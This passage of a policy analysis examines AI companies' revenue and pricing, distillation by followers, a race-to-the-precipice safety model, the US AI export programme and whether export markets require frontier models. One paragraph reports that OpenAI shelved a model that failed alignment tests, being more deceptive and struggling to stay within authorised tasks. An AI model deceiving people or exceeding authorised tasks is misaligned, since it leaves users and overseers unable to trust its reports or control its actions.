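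However, Anthropic's own work fits what it tells investors. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised it. A rival with a better research assistant could pull ahead faster, so a company that sells coding agents has a reason to improve them even when no customer is threatening to leave.

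Customers also care about price. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, to $12. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) mentions no cut for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, only a faster mode at twice the price. The cheapest model got the biggest discount, probably because its buyers have the most alternatives, including free open-weight models.

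Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and lower prices on new model versions, Nolan reports. If customers had bought just as much without those reductions, its revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, and its growth 52 percent instead of 47. Price cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown.

Companies have also begun to question how much they spend on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, said that some open models were as good without the price tag. But these complaints are weak evidence of what companies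 will do, since Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter after they appeared.

Whether a buyer cares more about capability or price depends largely on who checks the work. Friar argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful result, including retries and human oversight. A simple formula captures most of this:

cost of a finished task = (c + h) / p

Here c is the price of one attempt, h is the cost of having a person check it, and p is the chance that it succeeds. The formula assumes that the buyer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds and that the checker catches every failure.

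Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong model costs $1 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If software can check the answers for free, a finished task costs 20 cents with the cheap model and $1.11 with the strong one. If each check takes $5 of an employee's time, a finished task costs $10.20 with the cheap model and $6.67 with the strong one. The strong model is cheaper per finished task whenever a check costs more than about $1. With $5 checks, cutting the cheap model's price by 80 percent would lower the cost of a finished task only from $10.20 to $10.04.

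The kind of AI adoption a government promotes may affect how much pressure developers face to release stronger models. Many models can sort forms or transcribe speech adequately, and the results are easy to check, so suppliers compete on price. When a coding agent works alone for hours, an engineer has to review the result, so buyers will pay for agents that make fewer mistakes.

Price competition can still reward companies with strong models. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20 percent.

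### Cheap followers

If followers can copy a strong model cheaply, wide adoption might weaken the frontier race. In one method, distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions, record the answers and train another model to give similar ones. They never see the strong model's weights, but they avoid much of the cost of discovering what a good answer looks like. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a chatbot, Alpaca, by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written for less than $500. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, but a company with millions of accounts will struggle to spot everyone who does.

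A follower that spends little on research can charge low prices. If followers take most of the customers, most of the money from adoption doesn't reach the companies that advance the frontier. The followers cannot easily advance it themselves, because they need a better model to copy. Similarly, Marginal Revolution uses Acemoglu and Linn's result on drug research to examine how far lower drug prices would reduce the search for new drugs.

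Leaders can respond to cheap followers by releasing new models more often. In a hypothetical example, each new frontier model costs $3 billion to develop. Before subtracting that cost, it earns the leader either $500 million or $750 million a month until followers match it, and nothing afterwards. To stay ahead all year, the leader has to replace each model as soon as followers match it.

| Months until followers match a model | Models needed per year | Research cost per year | Left over at $500m a month | Left over at $750m a month |
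|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $3bn | $3bn | $6bn |
| 8 | 1.5 | $4.5bn | $1.5bn | $4.5bn |
| 6 | 2 | $6bn | $0 | $3bn |
| 4 | 3 | $9bn | –$3bn | $0 |

When followers copy faster, the leader at first spends more on research. If the leader earns $500 million a month from being ahead, its research spending doubles as the copying time falls from twelve months to six. If copying takes less than six months, no model earns back its cost, and a leader that relied on customers for funding would stop. If the leader earns $750 million a month, it can continue until the copying time falls to four months, when it is spending $9 billion a year on research.

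Imitation therefore weakens the race only when it is fast enough to eliminate the leader's profit. That is less likely when adoption brings the leader more paying customers, and more likely when people adopt open-weight models from other companies.

Real leaders would depart somewhat from the table. Customers often stay with a supplier after a cheaper model has caught up, because switching takes work or they trust the supplier's security, so a leader can release models a little more slowly than the table implies. Investors who expect a large reward later may also fund models that lose money now, as OpenAI's investors have done for years.

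Cheaper imitators had not wiped out the leading companies' profits by autumn 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, mostly because of the cost of short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts cost the company only about 3 percent of its revenue. For now, copying probably hurries the leading companies more than it deprives them of money.

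### Rivalry and safety

Copying also narrows the gap between companies, which can make them less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

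Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win only by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The rival therefore does better by cutting safety to win when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e.

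When e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

In this model, doubling every payoff leaves Δ/e unchanged, so a larger AI market would not by itself make the teams less careful. Adoption would increase the danger if it helped weaker teams catch up or made losing relatively worse, perhaps because customers rarely return to a supplier they have left.

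Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. AI companies publish test scores whenever they release a model. According to Huamani, Anthropic has urged other developers to publish regular figures on how much of their research AI performs. The public needs such figures to judge the risk, but a company that learns from them that it is only slightly behind might hurry to catch up.

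The model fits AI companies only partly. Its race has a single winner, whereas a real company can lose customers in one quarter and win them back in the next. The teams also lose everything in a disaster, but a company might bear only a fraction of the harm its AI caused, which would make it more reckless than the model predicts. Some customers will pay for safety, however. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has tried to make safety something AI companies compete on, but also that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He wants the industry to improve its models more slowly.

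Anthropic has declined to slow down much on its own. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to halt development under certain conditions, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Under the new policy, it would consider a pause only if it led the frontier and faced a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while less careful companies continued would not make the world safer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

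These decisions show that Anthropic pays close attention to its rivals, but they don't show that it does so to compete for customers. It might have made the same decisions if it feared only that a less careful company would build superintelligence first. Dave Karpf puts more weight on money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and points out that the company calling for a slower pace was winning.

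Companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure to release it. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Anthropic's growth was slowing at the time, and a strong new model from OpenAI might have won over some of its customers.

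OpenAI probably lost less from the delay than it might seem. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious. It already had another strong model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay shows that OpenAI would give up a month or two of sales, a much smaller sacrifice than its place among the leaders. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but a company can keep a model from customers and still use it for research.

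## What the United States sells under its AI export programme

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to help American companies sell AI abroad in complete packages. If the programme works, foreign customers will spend more with American AI companies. The amount that goes to frontier research depends on α, the share of the programme's sales that would not have happened otherwise, and λ, the share of those additional sales that reaches companies building frontier models.

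According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, the packages should reduce other countries' reliance on systems from adversarial nations and spread American standards. The Commerce Department picks the packages. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a body of federal agencies, can then support them with loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The companies must still comply with export controls.

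### What a package must contain

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports. Companies apply in groups called consortia, and each consortium's package must cover five layers of the AI stack:

1. hardware and infrastructure, which includes chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
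2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration.

The company that supplies the largest share of a layer, by value, must belong to the consortium. One company, the anchor member, leads the bid. It must be American, with its main office in the United States and no foreign parent.

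The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States, but it can accept less. The company that owns the model must normally be at least 51 percent American-owned. An open-weight model from a foreign developer can also qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it. Models from China and other "countries of concern" are ineligible.

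None of these rules sets a minimum capability for the model. A consortium could meet the model requirement with a small open-weight model that sorts applications for farm subsidies. A buyer can also take only some of the layers in a package, such as the chips without the models. λ can therefore be very low.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main model, but only in its own country. The rules call such a company a "national champion enterprise". For example, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, suggests a package for France in which the French developer Mistral provides the model and American firms provide the infrastructure. American laboratories would then earn nothing from the model.

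Under a separate plan, the Trump administration will name more than two dozen AI companies "American champions" to help them sell abroad, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. Helping OpenAI and Anthropic directly would raise λ much more than supporting a package in which a frontier model is one component among many.

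### What selected groups receive

The selected packages go on a menu that American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. A consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, priority when the Commerce Department reviews its export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The rules do not guarantee a licence, loan or customer.

Licence priority may have become more valuable on 19 November 2026, when a new chip rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft can equip a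 data centre in Brazil without a licence but a Brazilian company cannot.

Priority reviews will therefore mostly help sales to local companies, which can run a cheap open-weight model on the chips they buy. GPPi expects the programme to concentrate on large markets where Chinese companies already sell a great deal, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The new licence requirement covers two of these three countries.

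### From 78 applications to 33 consortia

The programme started slowly. The call for proposals came on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more, according to GPPi.

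On 16 November Commerce selected 33 consortia, about 42 percent of the applications. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies. They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Of these four, only Microsoft has a large business selling access to frontier models. IANS also notes that selection is not a contract, so the 33 consortia may have made few or no sales through the programme so far.

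A second route opened on 30 November for groups that want support for a single deal. They need to supply only the layers the deal requires, so a sale of chips and servers alone can qualify. Commerce can judge these applications more easily because it can ask whether government help would change a known buyer's mind. But a company that already has a buyer may be close to a sale without any help.

### The change of name

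The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. SI means whatever American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress.

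Under the current definition, a chatbot that books vaccinations counts as SI. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts this usage with the phrase's original meaning, which refers to the systems that advocates of an AGI strategy expect soon after AGI.

The new name is weak evidence that the exports are related to AGI, because Commerce published the package rules almost six months earlier and they contain no test of capability. But the name makes it harder for the government to argue in public that exports and AGI are separate. The Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a passage of the order that justifies the change by pointing to what "today's frontier systems" can do. The copy that Trump posted also has the signatures of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google.

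Foreign governments may also misread the label "SI". In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced an "SI Partnership" with Qatar and said it secured America's position as "the world's leading SI power". A Chinese official who did not know the legal definition could mistake a chip sale for part of a national push for superintelligence, and such fears speed up a race. The effect is probably small, since Chinese planners can see how many chips the United States is exporting and what American companies are training.

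### Where the money goes

The Qatar deal is an agreement between governments about chip exports, not one of the 33 packages. Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate.

The Commerce Department puts the value at tens of billions of dollars. If that means at least $20 billion, the value per chip is at least about $67,000, which probably includes servers and networking. At that price, QAI's share is worth about $6.7 billion. Companies that make and assemble the hardware would receive nearly all of that, and a frontier developer would earn money only if QAI later paid to use its models.

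QAI's chips could also reduce frontier research elsewhere. At the middle estimate for late 2026, each dollar of chips sold to users outside the frontier companies crowds out 15 cents of research, so QAI's order would crowd out about $1 billion. If the American operators also rented all their chips to customers outside the frontier companies, the total would rise to about $3 billion. These figures are probably too high for deliveries in 2028, because factories will have had time to expand by then.

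The 200,000 chips in American-run data centres could instead help frontier companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic rented them to serve customers in the Gulf, that company could keep more of its chips at home for research. The deal's effect on frontier development depends mainly on who the operators and their tenants are, and the announcement does not name them.

Revenue from business software is divided differently. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a selected package that runs on Salesforce's cloud system, Hyperforce, which uses American infrastructure, with Informatica managing the data. Customers build AI agents on a platform called Agentforce, using either Salesforce's own xGen models or models from other companies. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore earn money only when a customer's agents used its models, and would receive a fraction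 of what the customer paid Salesforce.

No public accounts break down any of these deals by layer, so the table uses invented but plausible figures to compare a state company that builds a data centre, a ministry that buys software like Salesforce's, and a bank that buys AI assistants directly from a frontier lab.

| Where each $100 goes | State data centre | Business software | Assistants from a frontier laboratory |
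|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $65 | – | – |
| Construction and power equipment | $25 | – | – |
| Cloud services | $4 | $20 | – |
| Data and security | $2 | $15 | $5 |
| Models | $2 | $15 | $80 |
| Applications and installation | $2 | $50 | $15 |
| Amount that reaches frontier companies | about $1 | about $8 | $80 |

Software still needs chips where there is a dash. The cloud company buys them with its $20, and the frontier laboratory pays for them out of its $80. The state data centre sends about $1 to frontier companies because it may use an open-weight model instead of a paid one. For business software, the $8 is based on the assumption that half of the model spending goes to the software company's own models.

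If the software company rented its cloud services from Google, the $20 for cloud would also go to a frontier developer. But each extra dollar adds at most a third as much research at Google as at Anthropic. Counting a third of the $20 would raise the $8 to about $15.

### Stargate UAE and foreign investment

Some foreign partners also invest directly in American AI infrastructure. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025. Through the programme, the company helps governments build data centres and expects them to invest in Stargate in return. It also offers them a version of ChatGPT for their citizens and a fund for local start-ups.

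The first project was Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Emirati money pays for capacity that OpenAI can use. The full gigawatt would equal about half of OpenAI's total capacity in 2025, though other customers will use part of the site.

In an agreement with the United States, also from May 2025, the United Arab Emirates committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home. A one-gigawatt American site to match the Abu Dhabi cluster would cost about $38 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. If frontier companies used half of that site for research, and a quarter of the money would not have come from anyone else, the investment would add about $4.8 billion of research capacity, or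 nearly $1 billion a year over five years.

The quarter is a guess and may be too high. Gulf investors were buying into American laboratories before the chip agreements. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined an OpenAI funding round in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined one at Anthropic in September 2025. Many others wanted to invest in both laboratories, so they could probably have replaced the Gulf investors. But the Gulf investors may have invested partly to help their countries get chips.

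The terms for Qatar are looser. The Commerce Department says the chip deal follows a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes direct investment in the United States. The department does not say how much of this will go to AI, and it does not make any investment a condition of the chip exports.

The partners announced Stargate UAE two months before Trump signed Executive Order 14320, so the export programme did not cause the deal. α and λ exclude foreign investment because both describe sales. A deal like this one can therefore add more to frontier research than its sales alone would, provided the investment would not have been made otherwise.

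### The government's case

Officials argue that other countries will build on either American or Chinese technology, and that the United States gains if they choose American technology. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the programme strengthens economic and national security and deepens ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says it will open markets for American companies and workers.

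A ready-made package could also help a buyer who does not know how to combine the layers. A small country's health ministry, for example, may struggle to negotiate separately with a chip company, a cloud company and a model developer. GPPi thinks the programme could offer such buyers good products on favourable financing terms. But it warns that Washington might use access to restricted chips to pressure them into buying American technology for the whole stack. Such pressure would raise λ if it forced buyers to take American frontier models along with the chips.

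The government does not present exports as an alternative to the frontier race. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt argues that the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it sells its AI to allies. The White House fact sheet also lists investment in AI development among the benefits of the order. These officials seem to hope that exports will help pay for frontier AI, which is what critics of adoption strategies warn will happen.

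### Deals that would happen anyway

American technology companies were already selling abroad without the programme. Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries, and Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration must use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. GPPi similarly worries that companies may let the government do work they would have paid for themselves, while officials claim credit for deals that needed no help.

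If the critics are right, α is low, and the programme would do little either to increase American influence or to speed up the frontier race. A programme that followed Winter-Levy and Tawil's advice would win sales that American companies would otherwise lose, so more of its sales would be additional and more money could reach frontier research. Someone who worries about the race might therefore prefer the less effective programme.

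The rules partly guard against supporting sales that don't need government help. Commerce generally prefers proposals for markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's from a country of concern. But the International Trade Administration allows Commerce to approve a package for any foreign market, and it uses no fixed scoring system. Applicants do not have to name a buyer, so officials often cannot know when they select a package whether a future sale would need their help.

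Export licences make α harder to define. QAI needed the government's permission to buy its chips, so in one sense the whole sale is additional. But the same government had imposed the licence requirement, so the Qatar deal adds nothing compared with a world without export controls. An estimate of the programme's effect should take existing controls as given and count only the extra sales that result from faster reviews, better finance or diplomatic help.

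### Estimates of α and λ

The programme is too new for α to be measured from its sales. The estimate here divides the sales that Commerce might credit to the programme over five years into sales that would not have happened without it, sales that would have happened two years later, and sales that would have happened at the same time. Sales brought forward by two years count as 40 percent additional, because the programme adds two years of revenue out of five. The estimate of λ combines the three deals in the earlier table in different proportions.

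| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that would not otherwise have happened | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Sales brought forward by two years | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| **α** | **0.11** | **0.32** | **0.60** |
| Additional sales from state data centres | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Additional sales from business software | 8% | 30% | 40% |
| Additional sales direct from frontier laboratories | 2% | 10% | 30% |
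| **λ** | **0.03** | **0.11** | **0.28** |

The percentages are judgements. In the middle column, data centres have the largest share because chips and buildings cost far more than software, and new sales are low because the lead companies already have customers abroad. λ depends mostly on how much foreign buyers spend directly with frontier laboratories, and that depends on whether they want the most capable models.

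Suppose Commerce credits the programme with $10 billion of sales, of which 30% are additional (α = 0.3), and 10% of the additional sales revenue reaches frontier companies (λ = 0.1). Those companies would receive $300 million, which would pay for about $135 million of frontier research at 45 cents of research per dollar. But the additional sales also include about $1.2 billion of chips for state data centres, which would crowd out about $175 million of research at the late-2026 rate. The programme would then reduce frontier research by about $40 million. If chip factories had five years to expand, the crowding out would fall to about $90 million, and the programme would increase frontier research by a little under $50 million.

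With the highest values in the table, the same $10 billion of sales would add about $600 million in research. Anthropic alone spent roughly ten times that on research compute in the first half of 2026.

A reasonable range for α is therefore 0.1 to 0.6, with a middle estimate of 0.3. For λ it is 0.03 to 0.3, with a middle estimate of 0.1. Government support for individual deals could push λ towards the bottom of its range if most of those deals are for chips, while government help in selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's products as those of national champions could push it towards the top.

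## Whether winning export markets requires the most capable models

If foreign buyers want the most capable models, a government must stay ahead in the frontier race to win export markets, so choosing adoption over AGI does little to reduce the pressure to race. If buyers will accept less capable models, a country could export AI while its laboratories worked at a slower pace.

### Separate leads in chips, cloud services and models

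A country can lead in one layer of the AI stack and trail in another. A chipmaker leads if its chips do more computation for the same money and electricity and it can deliver them in large numbers. A cloud company leads if it has data centres near its customers, meets their security rules and offers good terms. A model developer leads if its models can do harder tasks than anyone else's.

A lead in AI chips is much harder to lose than a lead in models. Masoud writes that a single company controls roughly 80 percent of the market for AI chips, and a challenger would need years to match its factories, software and engineers. Customers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and anyone can download an open-weight model for free.

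Companies can also profit from one layer without leading in the others. Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs Chinese open-weight models for large businesses. The venture capitalist Cynthia Zhang said in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue has passed $1 billion.

### The arguments

People who think exporters need the best model expect buyers to choose it whenever they can afford it. They also expect early buyers to stay because switching takes work, so a lead of a few months could bring years of sales. Having the best model might also help exporters sell the rest of the stack. A bank that picks a cloud company for its coding agent may end up buying storage and security there too.

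The argument about selling the whole stack applies equally to chips, which GPPi fears Washington could use to sell the other layers. The American lead looks more durable in chips than in models, so if strength in one layer helps sell the others, that layer may well be chips.

However, many jobs need only a competent model, and once buyers have one, they care about other things, such as price and control. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and that fear of such bills is making companies reconsider where they use frontier models. A company has more control with an open-weight model because it can keep private records on site and retrain the model on them. Zhang says that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark, which makes AI agents, are building their own models on Chinese ones to depend less on closed suppliers.

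Masoud argues that in many markets, financing terms and the capacity of local institutions shape governments' choices more than ideology does. In Asia Times, Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes that most Asian economies want affordable tools that work in local languages and do not tie them to one supplier.

### How many people use Chinese models

Chinese models offer a rough test of these arguments because they have consistently trailed the best American ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. If only the best models sold, Chinese models would have few users abroad.

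The most detailed study is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND report by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026). They estimated visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and 13 Chinese AI services between April 2024 and August 2025. Chinese sites had about 3 percent of visits before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Two months later they had 13 percent. By August their share had fallen to about 6 percent, while American sites had 93 percent. These figures include users in China, so the Chinese share abroad was smaller.

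Wang and Siler-Evans rejected price, language support and diplomacy as explanations for the pattern. Chinese companies charged software developers a sixth to a quarter of American prices, but about 98 percent of ChatGPT users paid nothing. Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported. Chinese embassies had made 401 announcements of AI cooperation and American embassies 304, but the researchers doubted that this influenced people choosing a chatbot. They concluded that capability had been the main barrier to the adoption of Chinese models, and that users switched readily once a Chinese model came close to American ones.

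The timing supports them, because Chinese companies gained users in early 2025 without becoming cheaper. But R1 also received enormous publicity, and some visitors may just have been curious. Price may have mattered too, because R1 was free while OpenAI reserved its comparable model for subscribers. R1 also narrowed the gap with the best American models without overtaking them, so the study is better evidence that exporters need to reach some level of capability than that they need to have the most capable models.

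Access also affects which models people use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, where people have limited access to American services. Its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, which Microsoft attributes to the free chatbot and partnerships with Chinese firms such as Huawei. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. Microsoft sells American models and bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for other devices, so the estimates are neither neutral nor exact.

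Website visits leave out use by software companies that build on AI models, which follows a very different pattern. On OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models handled about 16 percent of tokens by August 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, in the week ending 22 November 2026. Three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. The four most-used models were all Chinese "flash" versions, a label that companies usually give to smaller, cheaper models, so most of these developers were not choosing even the most capable Chinese models.

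OpenRouter is a small part of the market and attracts users who compare prices. It excludes requests that go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, which is how most large businesses buy. Token counts also overstate how much Chinese models earn relative to American ones. The six Chinese models handled 5.8 times as many tokens as the three American ones. If American tokens cost six times as much, the top of the range that Wang and Siler-Evans found in July 2025, both groups would earn about the same. Yicai Global notes that Chinese developers are struggling to turn traffic into revenue and that their rivals remain strong in high-value paid work.

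Another measure is how many modified versions of a model people make. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But nobody knows how many of these are in daily use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* urges policymakers to look closely at real deployment before they act.

### The four-month lag

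Exporters can charge a lot for a frontier model if it is far better than open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured this gap for Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap averaged four months, up from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025.

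Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, because it rests on a lenient test. Edwards and Emberson estimated each model's score many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. They also note that laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. The average gap was 8 points on their index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

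The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a range of four to seven months from the British government's AI safety institute.

One argument that exporters need the most capable models is that American developers earn far more than Chinese ones despite this lag being only months, so those months seem to be valuable. A sceptic can reply that governments often take longer than four months to sign a contract, and by the time a ministry's staff start using the model, a free one may do everything the ministry tested. This reply is weaker for subscriptions, because the supplier keeps replacing the model with a better one.

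Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months until late 2025 and by about four months in early 2026, so they were not catching up. Meanwhile, the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic more than tripled. If distance from the frontier decided sales, Chinese models should have lost a little ground there. More likely, they became good enough for many more jobs, and developers then chose on price. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few very heavy users could have caused part of the increase and the data come from people who were already willing to use cheap models.

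On balance, the lag is evidence that sellers do not need the most capable model to win sales for ordinary work, where a model only has to reach a certain standard. For tasks that even the best models often fail, a lead of a few months can still decide which model a buyer chooses.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and other agent work, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) advertises it as one of the fastest and cheapest models available, but its published comparisons show Ergo well behind the best closed models on some tasks. On software tasks from Amazon's businesses, Ergo succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Each Ergo attempt cost $1.41 on average, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at about a tenth of Opus 5.5's.

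The difference between the models depends heavily on the work:

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office automation (public test) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| Programming (public test, DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Programming (Amazon's private tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Very long programming jobs (Amazon's private tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Amazon chose the private tasks and ran most of the tests, but it had no reason to exaggerate how far its own model trailed. Ergo looks much closer to the frontier on the public programming test than on the private one, possibly because developers can prepare their models for public tests. If so, the lag in real work is longer than it appears from public scores.

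Amazon also has a reason to give the model away. Customers can run Ergo on their own hardware, but the fastest version runs on Amazon's chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that this version, which is still in a limited preview, writes 2,200 tokens a second. The ordinary version on Amazon's cloud writes a little over 400. Ergo can therefore attract chip and cloud customers without being the best model. Customers who need a stronger model can use Anthropic's through Amazon's cloud.

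### A ministry that wants a local-language assistant

If a ministry in a middle-income country wants an assistant to answer questions about pensions in the national language, capability matters at first because the model must understand that language. In South Korea, AI use rose as models got better at Korean. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest increase of any country that Microsoft measured. Better Korean was only part of the cause, since new government policies and a craze for AI-generated cartoons also contributed.

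Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Japan, where AI use grew as models got better at Japanese. But a model can answer pension questions accurately without being able to prove theorems. Once several models can do the job, the ministry can choose among them for reasons other than capability.

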